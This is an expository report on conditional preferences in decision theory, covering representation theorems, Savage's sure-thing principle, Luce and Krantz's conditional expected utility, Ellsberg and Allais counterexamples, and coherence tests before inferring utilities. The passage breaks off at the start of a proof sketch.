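# Conditional preferences, single utilities and tests of coherence before inferring values

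## Conditional acts and the question of a single representation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and values. In the standard model, a coherent agent has a probability, which measures how likely it thinks each possibility is, and a utility, which measures how much it values each outcome. It chooses the option with the highest average utility. Observers can't see probabilities or utilities directly, so they infer them from the agent's choices or from which of two options it says it prefers. A representation theorem justifies this inference. It is a proof that a given numerical formula describes any preferences that meet certain conditions. Economists and psychologists have long worked this way, and some researchers now do the same with AI systems.

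Much of what an agent prefers depends on what it supposes or has learned. Someone may generally prefer the car to the train, but prefer the train on the supposition that it snows. Such an agent has a ranking of its options for each thing it might suppose. Each ranking may look sensible on its own, but the rankings may not all come from the same values and beliefs.

### States, acts and suppositions

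A fruit grower must decide this afternoon whether to pick the crop early or wait. The night may bring frost, be cold without frost, or be mild. These three possibilities are the *states*. Exactly one will occur, and the grower does not know which and cannot influence it. An *event* is a set of states, so "a cold night" is the event {frost, cold}. A *consequence* is what the grower ends up with and cares about, here a full crop, a small crop or none. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Picking early yields a small crop in all three states, while waiting yields nothing after a frost and a full crop otherwise. This definition of an act comes from Leonard Savage, as Fishburn explains in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the theories that had appeared by 1980.

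Numbers can represent a ranking only if the ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if b is at least as good as a, and c is at least as good as b, then c is at least as good as a). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, these two conditions are also sufficient for a finite set of options, but the resulting numbers record only the order. Preferences over lotteries can also show the relative distances between options. Suppose the grower is indifferent between a small crop for certain and a lottery that gives a full crop with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. Then a small crop lies six tenths of the way from none to full, so if none has *utility* 0 and full has utility 10, small has utility 6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the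 same constant to each, changes nothing that the agent's choices could reveal.

A *conditional act*, written f|E, is the act f considered only on the states in the event E. A *conditional preference* ranks acts on the supposition that E holds, or after learning that it does. The *conditional probability* P(s|E) is the probability of state s on that supposition, and for a state in E it equals P(s)/P(E) if P(E) > 0. Suppose the grower assigns probability 0.3 to frost, 0.2 to cold and 0.5 to mild. Waiting has an expected utility of 7 and picking has 6, so the grower waits. Given a cold night, the probability of frost rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, the expected utility of waiting falls to 4, and the grower picks. The grower's values stay the same, and the preference changes only because the grower now takes a cold night for granted.

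The general formula behind these verdicts is that f|A is at least as good as g|B exactly when

Σ P(s|A) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s|B) u(g(s)),

where the first sum runs over the states in A and the second over those in B. Fishburn gives a version of it with integrals and attributes it to the mathematical psychologists Luce and Krantz, who published their theory in 1971. If A and B are the same event, the formula covers a comparison *within* an event, f|E against g|E, such as picking against waiting given a cold night. If they differ, it covers a comparison *across* events: waiting given no frost (utility 10) beats picking given a cold night (utility 6). Comparisons of the first kind are familiar, since any decision made after some piece of news is one. Those of the second kind are odder, because nobody gets to choose which supposition is true, and Fishburn, whose own theory relies on them, grants that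 they may raise conceptual difficulties. They also bring in a commitment of their own. An act that yields the same consequence x in every state has expected utility u(x) on any supposition whatever, so x|A and x|B have to be equally good. A hot drink must be worth as much given a mild night as given a frost, unless the description of the consequence already includes the weather.

Under the formula above, the agent evaluates f|E as though E held, so a prize worth 10 that depends on an event of probability 0.1 is still worth 10. This is easy to confuse with a bet that pays only if E happens. Fishburn lists four readings of a conditional act, and one of them is such a bet, an ordinary act that yields f's consequences inside E and the status quo outside it. On that reading the same prize is worth 1, if the status quo counts as 0. Bradley (2006) makes the difference explicit in *A Unified Bayesian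 Decision Theory*, where the desirability of a prospect of the form "h if f" is the desirability of h given f, multiplied by the probability of f.

For Luce and Krantz, adopting an act can itself narrow down the states, as taking the plane rules out a car crash. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, objects that the event E then amounts to the agent's performing the act, so P(E) becomes a probability the agent assigns to its own choice. No bet could measure such a probability, because an agent betting on what it will itself do looks at how much it stands to gain and can ignore the odds. Spohn therefore takes f|E to be the act f on the hypothesis that the agent has learned E, and notes that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who had learned E would calculate exactly as in the formula. Joyce (1999) describes the basic quantity in Fishburn's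 conditional theory in much the same way, as the utility of an action on the hypothesis that some condition obtains. This reading seems the most workable, and it gives a clear sense to questions an experimenter might put to an agent.

### One representation or many

The main problem arises even with comparisons within events alone. Suppose that for each event E there is some probability and some utility whose expected values reproduce the agent's ranking given E. The agent then has *separate representations*, and the probability and utility for one event need not be related to those for another. A *joint representation* is a single utility and a single conditional probability that together reproduce all the rankings. Decision theorists seem to have no agreed name for the requirement that an agent have a joint representation, so this report uses "strong rationality".

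An agent with separate representations for different events, rather than a single one, may value money above reputation on one supposition and reputation above money on another, without fault in either case. Its utilities for the two events have no common zero or unit, so comparing them is meaningless, much as comparing two people's utilities is. *Decision Theory* gives the standard reason why utilities can't be meaningfully compared between people.

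A joint representation ties beliefs together as well, through the chain rule:

P(A∩B|C) = P(A|B∩C) P(B|C).

For the grower, the probability of frost is the probability of a cold night (0.5) times the probability of frost given a cold night (0.6), which is 0.3. When the events have positive probability, this multiplication rule follows from defining conditional probability by division. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2020), in *Modeling agent's conditional preferences under objective ambiguity in Dempster-Shafer theory*, instead make the rule part of the definition, so that it also applies when the conditioning event has probability zero and division is impossible.

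Their main theorem shows what it takes to get from separate representations to a joint one. They begin with a finite set of states and a family of rankings, one for each non-empty event, over acts that yield lotteries whose odds the agent may know only in part. Five familiar conditions apply to each ranking by itself, completeness and transitivity among them, and these already deliver a probability and a utility for each event. At this stage nothing connects one event's numbers with another's. Three more conditions make the connection:

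- Given H, only what the acts yield inside H matters.
- If one fixed prospect is at least as good as another given one state, it is at least as good given any other state.
- If g is at least as good as f given H, and also given K, and H and K do not overlap, then g is at least as good as f given that one or the other holds.

The proof starts with a single state and the best and worst consequences there. For every other consequence, there is a lottery between those two that the agent likes equally well, say one with odds of 60 to 40. By the second condition, the agent is indifferent at the same odds given any other single state. By the third, the same is true given a pair of states, then three, and so on up to every event, so all the separate utilities coincide. A similar argument that also uses the first condition yields the chain rule. A ninth condition deals with the partly known odds,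 about which the agent assumes the worst. The resulting probability is unique, and the utility is unique apart from its zero and unit.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses a weaker representation, with one probability and a utility that may give the same consequence different values in different states. The probability is then unique only if the agent meets a stronger condition.

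### Three bets without a joint representation

An agent can bet on state 1, state 2 or state 3. Each bet wins the same prize if its state occurs and nothing otherwise. An experimenter asks the agent for three conditional preferences, and each can be represented with a utility of 1 for the prize and 0 for winning nothing.

| Supposition | Preference | Probabilities that fit this ranking |
|---|---|---|
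| State 1 or 2 | Indifferent between betting on 1 and on 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| State 2 or 3 | Indifferent between betting on 2 and on 3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| State 1 or 3 | Strictly prefers betting on 1 | for instance 2/3 and 1/3 |

The three representations share a utility, so the problem lies in the beliefs. To see that no joint representation exists, let S be the whole set {1, 2, 3} and write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of the three states given S. By the chain rule, p₁ is P(1|{1,2}) times P({1,2}|S), and p₂ is P(2|{1,2}) times the same factor. The agent's indifference makes P(1|{1,2}) and P(2|{1,2}) equal, so p₁ = p₂. In the same way p₂ = p₃, so each is 1/3 and P({1,3}|S) is 2/3. But p₁ is also P(1|{1,3}) times 2/3, and p₃ is P(3|{1,3}) times 2/3. The agent's strict preference makes P(1|{1,3}) and P(3|{1,3}) unequal, so p₁ ≠ p₃, which is a contradiction.

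Giving the prize a different utility does not help. If it had the same utility as nothing, the agent would have no strict preference, and any difference between the two leads to the same contradiction. Letting the prize be worth more in some states than in others does not help either, as long as every state has positive probability. The first two answers then imply that probability times value is equal across all three states, which contradicts the third.

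The pattern resembles intransitivity, but no single ranking contains a cycle, because each comparison is made under a different supposition. The three pairs of probabilities don't violate the chain rule among themselves either, since none of the three events contains another. The conflict arises only when S is included, even though the agent has expressed no preference given S. S is included because Petturiti and Vantaggi define a conditional probability on a class of events that includes their unions, so beliefs about "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" require a belief about all three states.

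The inconsistency can cost the agent money. Suppose it values small sums in proportion to their size, has the probabilities in the table, and accepts bets that are called off if their condition is false. Given 1 or 3, it will accept a bet that wins £10 in state 1 and loses £13 in state 3, which is worth about £2.33 to it on average. Given 1 or 2, it will accept a bet that loses £11 in state 1 and wins £11 in state 2. Given 2 or 3, it will accept one that loses £12 in state 2 and wins £12 in state 3. Together the three bets lose exactly £1 in every state, so they form a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

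A statistical fit returns numbers whether or not the conditions for a representation hold, which is a problem for anyone inferring values or beliefs from choices. Suppose the agent chooses a hundred times between bets on each pair of three states, splitting 50–50 between states 1 and 2, 50–50 between states 2 and 3, and 90–10 between states 1 and 3. If an analyst assumes that the chance of picking a bet is proportional to the probability of its state, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the three states probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. On those figures, the agent should pick state 1 over state 2 about 64 times in a hundred and over state 3 about 76 times, but it does so 50 and 90 times. Yet the three probabilities are positive and add up to one, as they would for a coherent agent. If the options were outcomes instead of bets, the same procedure would return utilities, which could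 just as easily be mistaken for the agent's values.

Petturiti and Vantaggi therefore check that an agent's comparisons are consistent before estimating P or u. Even when they are, a finite number of arbitrary comparisons does not in general determine a single probability or utility.

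## Deriving conditional preferences from one overall ranking

Petturiti and Vantaggi begin with a separate ranking for every event and then add conditions that connect the rankings. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage instead began with a single ranking of acts, the one an agent has before it learns anything, and showed how to derive every conditional ranking from it. When this works, the agent has a joint representation, at least for events of positive probability, because all its conditional rankings come from the same probability and utility.

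### Savage's construction

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the grower would rather pick or wait given a cold night, but can only ask about choices the grower makes this afternoon. The observer can invent two acts that differ only on a cold night, when one has the same result as picking and the other has the same result as waiting. Both yield a full crop on a mild night. The grower's probabilities, as before, are 0.3 for a cold night with frost, 0.2 for a cold night without frost and 0.5 for a mild night. The utilities are 0 for no crop, 6 for picking and 10 for a full crop. The picking version then has an expected utility of 8 and the waiting version 7. If both acts yield nothing on a mild night, the figures are 3 and 2. The grower prefers the picking version by the same margin in both cases, because the mild night adds the same amount to each act's expected utility.

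fEh denotes the act that yields what f yields if the event E occurs and what h yields otherwise. Under the *sure-thing principle*, if fEh is at least as good as gEh for one h, it is at least as good for every h. Savage could then define f as at least as good as g given E whenever fEh is at least as good as gEh. Without the principle, the ranking of fEh and gEh could depend on h, and the definition would fail.

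The conditional probabilities follow by cancellation. For an expected-utility maximiser, fEh is at least as good as gEh exactly when

Σ_E P(s) u(f(s)) + Σ_notE P(s) u(h(s)) ≥ Σ_E P(s) u(g(s)) + Σ_notE P(s) u(h(s)).

The sums outside E are identical and drop out. Dividing what remains by P(E) gives

Σ_E [P(s)/P(E)] u(f(s)) ≥ Σ_E [P(s)/P(E)] u(g(s)).

The weights P(s)/P(E) are the original weights, rescaled to add up to one within E, so they involve no further assumption about how the agent learns. If P(E) is zero, the division is impossible and all acts tie given E, so this case needs a different theory.

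The sure-thing principle is one of six axioms, which *Decision Theory* sets out in full. In plain words they are:

- The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle holds.
- The agent ranks any two consequences the same way given any event it does not rule out.
- If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would still do so for a different prize.
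- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- If g is better than f, the agent can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing f or g on any one of them, to any consequence at all, leaves g better.

Savage derived from these axioms a unique probability and a utility that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The observer learns which of two events the agent thinks is more likely by seeing which one it would rather stake a prize on. The last axiom allows those comparisons to be turned into numbers because it guarantees that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, such as a particular long sequence of coin tosses. The grower's three states are too few to satisfy this axiom unless they are combined with the results of coin tosses.

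Savage motivated the principle with a story quoted in *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* (Berton, Doldi and Maggis, 2024). A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. The rule he uses follows from Savage's definition. If f is at least as good as g given E, then f is at least as good as gEf, which differs from f only inside E. If f is also at least as good as g given not-E, then gEf is at least as good as g, which differs from gEf only outside E. By transitivity, f is at least as good as g.

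Berton and colleagues consider rankings of uncertain sums of money that are continuous and always favour more money. Suppose the agent will learn whether E holds. A conditional equivalent of a payoff f is a pair of sums, one for E and one for not-E, that the agent would accept in exchange for f, whether the exchange covers E alone, not-E alone or both. They prove that the sure-thing principle is necessary and sufficient for every payoff to have such an equivalent, for every kind of information. But the utility in their representation may vary with the state, so deriving a single utility for all states requires Savage's other axioms.

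His method requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including some that make little sense. If "a hot drink on a frosty night" is a consequence, for example, the agent must rank an act that yields it on a mild night. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, raise a related problem with a doctor choosing between drugs. A drug's effect varies continuously with the patient's blood chemistry, so no possible treatment behaves like one drug up to some exact cholesterol level and like another above it. They therefore take the conditional rankings as given, only for events the agent could observe, and still obtain a single utility and a unique probability.

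The sure-thing principle is also unreasonable if the agent's choice affects which state occurs, as *Decision Theory* explains. A smoker may prefer smoking whether their life will be long or short, but it doesn't follow that smoking is better overall, because smoking makes a short life more likely.

### The version with lotteries

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler route in 1963. Their acts assign a lottery with known odds to each state. For example, an act might yield a full crop for certain after a mild night and a 50–50 chance of a small crop after a frost. Two acts f and g can be mixed state by state, so that a half-and-half mixture gives equal chances of f's lottery and g's lottery in each state.

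The ranking must again be complete and transitive, and must place at least one act strictly above another. It must be continuous, so that small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. It must also be monotonic, meaning that f is at least as good as g whenever f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state. The remaining axiom, *independence*, requires that mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, never changes their order.

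Independence implies the sure-thing principle. Suppose fEh is at least as good as gEh, and let k be any other act. Mix both sides half-and-half with gEk:

½ fEh + ½ gEk is at least as good as ½ gEh + ½ gEk.

The left-hand mixture gives f or g with equal chances inside E, and h or k with equal chances outside it. So does ½ gEh + ½ fEk, so the two mixtures are the same act. Substituting one for the other shows that ½ gEh + ½ fEk is at least as good as ½ gEh + ½ gEk. Both of these contain gEh in the same proportion, so by independence fEk is at least as good as gEk, and replacing h with k has not changed the ranking.

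Lotteries also make probabilities easy to measure. If the grower is indifferent between receiving a full crop only if there is frost and a lottery with a 0.3 chance of a full crop, the grower's probability of frost is 0.3. Three states are enough, without long runs of coin tosses. But the method assumes that the agent believes the odds it is told.

### Choices that leave the conditional ranking undefined

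Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known counterexample in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can bet on its colour.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

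Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. Each time, they pick the bet whose odds they know over the one whose odds they don't. Let E be "not yellow". If E occurs, a bet on red pays the same as a bet on red-or-yellow, and a bet on black pays the same as a bet on black-or-yellow. Under Savage's definition, red is better than black given E if both bets pay $0 on yellow, but black is better than red if both pay $100 on yellow. The overall ranking therefore doesn't determine which is better given E. No probabilities fit these choices either, because red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

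The same thing can happen when all the odds are known. *Decision Theory* gives a version of Maurice Allais's example that uses a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄. When Kahneman and Tversky offered participants choices with these odds and sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979), 82% chose the certain 2,400 in the first pair and 83% chose the chance of 2,500 in the second. If $0 has utility 0, preferring L₂ to L₁ implies that 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500), and preferring L₃ to L₄ implies the reverse. For people who make both choices, the ranking given "tickets 1 to 34" therefore depends on whether the other 66 tickets pay $2,400 or nothing.

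People often explain that drawing ticket 1 is worse under L₁ than under L₃, because with L₁ they gave up a certain $2,400. If an observer accepts this and treats "nothing, after giving up a certain $2,400" as a separate consequence, the choices are consistent with the sure-thing principle. But Savage's theorem then requires the agent to rank acts that yield this consequence where no certain $2,400 was on offer. An observer who can redescribe consequences after seeing the choices could also excuse almost any violation, so the observer needs to fix the descriptions in advance.

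Tversky and Shafir tested the businessman's reasoning in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same gamble again. When the students imagined having won, 69% accepted, and when they imagined having lost, 59% did. When they did not know the result, only 36% accepted. The same students answered all three versions, some days apart, and most of those who accepted after both a win and a loss refused when they did not know. No joint representation is consistent with this, because the value of accepting without knowing is an average of its values given a win and given a loss. Tversky and Shafir's explanation was that winners have a reason to play again (they can afford to) and so do losers (they want their money back), but people who don't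 know the result have neither reason clearly in mind.

In a second problem, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. If they had passed, 54% would buy it, and if they had failed, 57% would. If they did not yet know the result, only 32% would buy it, while 61% would pay a $5 fee to postpone the decision until they knew. These figures are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look, because different students answered each version. If the students who would buy after passing are mostly not those who would buy after failing, many of them have good reason to pay for the information.

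Later attempts to repeat the findings had mixed results. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) ran four experiments with the repeated gamble, the clearest demonstration of the disjunction effect, and did not find the effect. Ziano and colleagues (2021) tested both problems with 890 participants and found a slightly stronger effect than the original in the holiday problem, but no reliable effect in the repeated gamble. The disjunction effect therefore seems less secure than the Allais pattern.

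### Starting from the conditional rankings

Savage's definition assigns an agent a conditional ranking whether or not the agent would act on it. An agent may satisfy all six axioms now and still depart from that ranking when the news arrives. A theory that covers such an agent has to treat the later rankings as separate facts and ask how they relate to the earlier one. Ghirardato (2002) did this in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* and gave a formal proof of results that economists had long relied on without one.

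Two conditions do the work. *Consequentialism* is the requirement that the ranking given E depend only on what acts yield inside E. As Galanis puts it, past actions, forgone payoffs and unrealised events must not matter. *Dynamic consistency* is the requirement that plans survive the news: if f and g agree outside E, the agent prefers f to g given E exactly when it preferred f to g beforehand. (This applies to events the agent does not rule out.)

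Suppose the overall ranking has a probability P and a utility u. To find how the agent ranks f and g given E:

1. Replace whatever f and g yield outside E with what some act h yields there. By consequentialism, this does not affect their ranking given E, so f is at least as good as g given E exactly when fEh is at least as good as gEh given E.
2. The acts fEh and gEh agree outside E. By dynamic consistency, their ranking given E is the same as their overall ranking.
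3. The overall ranking of fEh and gEh depends on expected utility. The terms outside E cancel as before, and dividing by P(E) leaves the expected utilities of f and g under the weights P(s)/P(E).

Utility u and the conditional probability P(s|E) therefore represent the ranking given E. If the set of acts is rich enough to make probabilities unique, as it is with lotteries, no other probability represents this ranking, so the agent must update by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Since every conditional probability comes from the same P, the chain rule also holds, and the agent has a joint representation for all events of positive probability.

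The first two steps do not use expected utility. They show the sure-thing principle, that the overall ranking of fEh and gEh matches the ranking of f and g given E, whatever h is. An agent that violates the principle on some event must therefore violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency on that event.

### One utility for every event

Bayesian updating covers only beliefs, so an agent could update its beliefs correctly on the news and still change its attitude to risk. Suppose the grower plans to pick if the forecast is for a cold night. After that forecast, the grower correctly raises the probability of frost to 0.6 but also becomes bolder. A small crop now has utility 3, while losing the whole crop still has utility 0 and a full crop 10. Waiting has an expected utility of 4 and picking has 3, so the grower abandons the plan and waits.

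The order of the three crops never changed in this example, so a condition on sure consequences alone is too weak to exclude it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) includes such a condition in its axiom on the consistency of preferences: news does not change how the agent ranks consequences it is certain to get. But the axiom also requires that if two acts have the same consequences outside an event, the agent's preference between them stays the same given that event.

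*Risk invariance*, the condition that the agent ranks lotteries with known odds the same way given any event, directly rules out the grower's change of heart. The grower was indifferent between a small crop and a 60–40 lottery over full and none, and under risk invariance this holds given any event. If none is 0 and full is 10 on every event's scale, small is therefore 6 on all of them. In general, two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit, which an observer can choose to match, so every event's utility "can be taken to be" the same one. Siniscalchi (2011) states the converse of the updating result, which is that if risk preferences do not change and the agent updates by Bayes' rule, its behaviour is dynamically consistent.

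A joint representation needs both risk invariance, which connects utilities across suppositions, and Bayes' rule, which connects beliefs. The agent with three bets in the previous section valued the prize in the same way on every supposition but still had no joint representation, so risk invariance is not enough. The example of the bolder grower shows that Bayes' rule is not enough either.

### Ambiguity aversion and changes of plan

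People who make Ellsberg's choices dislike *ambiguity*, or uncertainty with unknown odds. A common model represents their beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one and assumes they judge each bet by its worst case. A bet on red always has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black might have none. A bet on black-or-yellow always has a 2/3 chance, while one on red-or-yellow might have only 1/3. The model therefore predicts the choices people make, which are red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow.

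*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* defends such preferences on the ground that a theory of rational belief ought to distinguish well-founded judgements from arbitrary ones. A single probability cannot do so, because it gives the same 1/3 to red, where the agent has counted the balls, and to black, where the agent has assumed an even split for lack of evidence. Preferring the bet with known odds is then a reasonable response to a real difference in evidence.

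The reply is that the agent's preferences can leave it worse off when it learns something. Suppose it chooses black-or-yellow and then hears that the ball is not yellow. If the urn has b black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. An agent that updates each probability in its set by Bayes' rule and still judges bets by their worst case now prefers red. It will pay, say, $5 to exchange its bet for one on red. It ends up with $95 if the ball is red and loses $5 if it is black. If the ball is yellow, it makes no exchange and wins $100. Choosing red-or-yellow at the start would have paid $100 for red, $0 for black and $100 for yellow, which is $5 better if the ball is red or black and the same if it is yellow.

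Only a *naive* agent, one that does not foresee its change of mind, loses money this way. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the exchange and takes red-or-yellow from the start. It loses no money, but it would pay someone to hold it to black-or-yellow, so it treats its future preferences as an obstacle. A *resolute* agent keeps to black-or-yellow after the news because that was the plan. Resoluteness restores dynamic consistency but violates consequentialism, because the agent's choice between red and black now depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though it knows the ball is not yellow.

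*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* develops dynamically consistent updating rules. In the urn, for example, an agent that had planned on black-or-yellow could keep only the probabilities on which there are at least 30 black balls. The worst-case probability is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent sticks with black.

The dispute is therefore about whether a payoff that can no longer occur may reasonably affect a choice. The risk of a dominated result does not settle this, because resolute agents avoid that result. But the answer makes little difference to someone who wants to infer a utility. A resolute agent has no single ranking given "not yellow" for a joint representation to reproduce, and a naive or sophisticated agent has a ranking that conflicts with its earlier choices.

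People appear to differ in how they handle the conflict. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* analyses data from an economic experiment and rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. It sorts those who do not maximise subjective expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated types.

### News the agent doubts

So far the agent has learned for certain that an event holds. More often it receives a signal, such as a frost warning, and a claim about how reliable the signal is. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that may not believe the claim. Suppose a weather service states that it issues warnings on 80% of frosty nights and 10% of others. If the grower's prior probability of frost is 0.3, then by Bayes' rule a warning should raise it to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. If the stated rates were 8% and 1%, the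 result would still be about 0.77, because only their ratio matters.

Now suppose the grower has 90% trust in the service and suspects, with the other 10%, that the equipment is faulty and sends a warning every night. In Noor and Yang's model, the agent applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the stated and the suspected process. The probability of frost after a warning becomes about 0.65 for the ordinary service and 0.40 for the one that rarely issues warnings. A rare signal is more likely to have come from the fault, so the grower's trust falls to 74% for the ordinary service and 22% for the other. Noor and Yang prove that this sensitivity to a signal's rarity distinguishes a doubtful Bayesian from a trusting one. If an agent satisfies their other axioms, but not necessarily the requirement that only the ratio matters, it must update on some such mixture.

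The grower's plans can be consistent throughout. Noor and Yang show that, for an expected-utility maximiser that can make plans contingent on signals, dynamic consistency holds exactly when the agent updates by Bayes' rule on *some* view of how the signals arise. That view need not be accurate or match what the agent has been told. An observer who calculates 0.77 and sees the grower act on 0.40 has evidence that the grower either doubts the information or updates incorrectly, but cannot tell which from the posterior alone. Doubt seems to be normal. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information they received.

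A forecaster might say only that there is an 80% chance of a cold night, which is neither an event nor a signal with stated reliability. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) extends dynamic consistency to such statements. Its condition requires the grower to keep the relative odds of frost and cold without frost at 3 to 2, which gives probabilities of 0.48 for frost, 0.32 for cold without frost and 0.2 for a night that isn't cold. Waiting is then worth 5.2, so the grower picks. The condition doesn't always determine what an agent should believe. After hearing that frost is at least twice as likely as cold without frost, two agents with the same prior can both satisfy it and end up with different beliefs. Agents can also discover possibilities they had never conceived of, and for which they had no prior. *Predicting the Unpredictable under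 Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) examines when the relative odds of the familiar possibilities should stay the same after such a discovery.

A procedure can also resemble Bayesian updating without expressing conditional beliefs. Statisticians often reweight a starting distribution using a measure they choose of how badly each candidate value fits the data (a *loss*). McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, it is a rule for choosing among the candidates. Such a rule still gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or two, so this consistency does not prove that an agent is conditioning a probability.

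These results limit what an observer can conclude from choices made after the news. Dominiak and colleagues show that practically every way of updating counts as Bayesian if the observer treats each statement as a signal and lets the agent hold any view about when people make such statements. To test dynamic consistency, the observer also needs the agent's earlier choices, including bets on which statement it will hear. From those bets, the observer can infer how the agent thinks the signals arise, and so work out in advance what it should believe after each one.

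## Ranking acts that are conditional on different events

Savage's method ranks acts separately for each event, so it does not determine whether waiting given no frost is better than picking given a cold night. Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, instead put all conditional acts in a single ranking, including those conditional on different events, and derived both probability and utility from it.

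### The acts and the axioms

Let f_A denote the conditional act f|A. The event A must be *non-null*, meaning the agent does not rule it out. If A and B do not overlap, f_A ∪ g_B is the act that yields what f yields in A and what g yields in B. For example, let A be a cold night without frost and B a night with frost. Joining "wait" on A to "pick" on B gives an act for cold nights that saves the small crop if there is frost and the full crop otherwise. The grower can't carry out this act, because the grower must decide before nightfall, but the theory still requires the grower to rank it.

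Fishburn sets out the nine axioms. In the table, ≿ means "at least as good as", ≻ means "better than" and ∼ means "equally good". Events joined by ∪ never overlap.

| Axiom in words | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is complete and transitive. | f_A ≿ g_B or g_B ≿ f_A; if f_A ≿ g_B and g_B ≿ h_C, then f_A ≿ h_C | Rationality |
| Joining two equally good acts gives an act that is just as good. | If f_A ∼ g_B, then f_A ∪ g_B ∼ f_A | Rationality |
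| Improving one part improves the whole (a sure-thing principle). | f_A ≻ h_A exactly when f_A ∪ g_B ≻ h_A ∪ g_B | Rationality |
| Differences between acts on A match those between equally good acts on B. | If f¹_A ∪ h_B ≿ f²_A ∪ k_B, f³_A ∪ h_B ∼ f⁴_A ∪ k_B and each gⁱ_B ∼ fⁱ_A, then the step from g² to g¹ is at least as large as the step from g⁴ to g³ | Rationality |
| An event is null exactly when adding it to an act never matters. | R is null exactly when k_E ∼ k_A for every act k on E = A ∪ R | Rationality |
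| No difference is infinitely larger than another (the Archimedean axiom). | Any sequence f¹_A, f²_A, … of equally spaced acts that lies between two fixed acts is finite | Technical |
| The ranking includes all joined and restricted acts. | If it includes f_A and g_B, it includes f_A ∪ g_B, and f_C for every non-null C inside A | Structural |
| There are enough events, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. | At least three non-null events do not overlap; some f_A ≻ g_B | Structural |
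| There is always an act that fills a gap (solvability). | For every g_B and every A, some h_A ∼ g_B; if f_A ∪ g_B ≿ k_D ≿ l_A ∪ g_B, where D = A ∪ B, then some h_A ∪ g_B ∼ k_D | Structural |

The fourth axiom allows improvements on A to be compared in size. Suppose k_B is better than h_B, and moving from f⁴ to f³ on A exactly makes up for having h instead of k on B. Any other improvement on A that exactly makes up for the same difference on B is equally large. A chain of such improvements forms a scale with equal steps, and the Archimedean axiom guarantees that a finite number of steps reaches any act.

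An agent that violates any of the first six axioms cannot have the representation, but the six are not equally convincing as demands of rationality. Bradley, for example, includes completeness among his own axioms but denies that it is strictly a principle of rationality. By contrast, an agent can violate the three structural axioms and still be coherent. The grower is coherent but violates solvability. Waiting given a cold night is worth 4, but an act given frost alone can be worth only 0, 6 or 10, so no act given frost alone is equally good.

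Another reason solvability is a strong condition is that it implies that utilities have the same range on every non-null event. If a traveller thinks a crash is possible, there must be some act that is as good given a crash as the best act given a safe flight. Luce and Krantz acknowledged that their structural conditions were strong, but showed that they are less demanding than Savage's.

### The averaging formula

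Luce and Krantz's theorem delivers a utility u for conditional acts and a probability P for events. The utilities reproduce the ranking, and for any A and B that do not overlap,

u(f_A ∪ g_B) = p u(f_A) + (1 − p) u(g_B),

where p is P(A|A∪B) and 1 − p is therefore P(B|A∪B).

This follows at once if u(f_A) is an expected utility, the sum of P(s|A) u(f(s)) over the states in A. By the chain rule, P(s|A∪B) equals P(s|A) P(A|A∪B) for each state in A, and the same holds for B. Splitting the sum for the joined act into its two parts therefore gives the formula. But Luce and Krantz had to derive it without assuming either probabilities or expected utilities. The argument runs roughly as follows:

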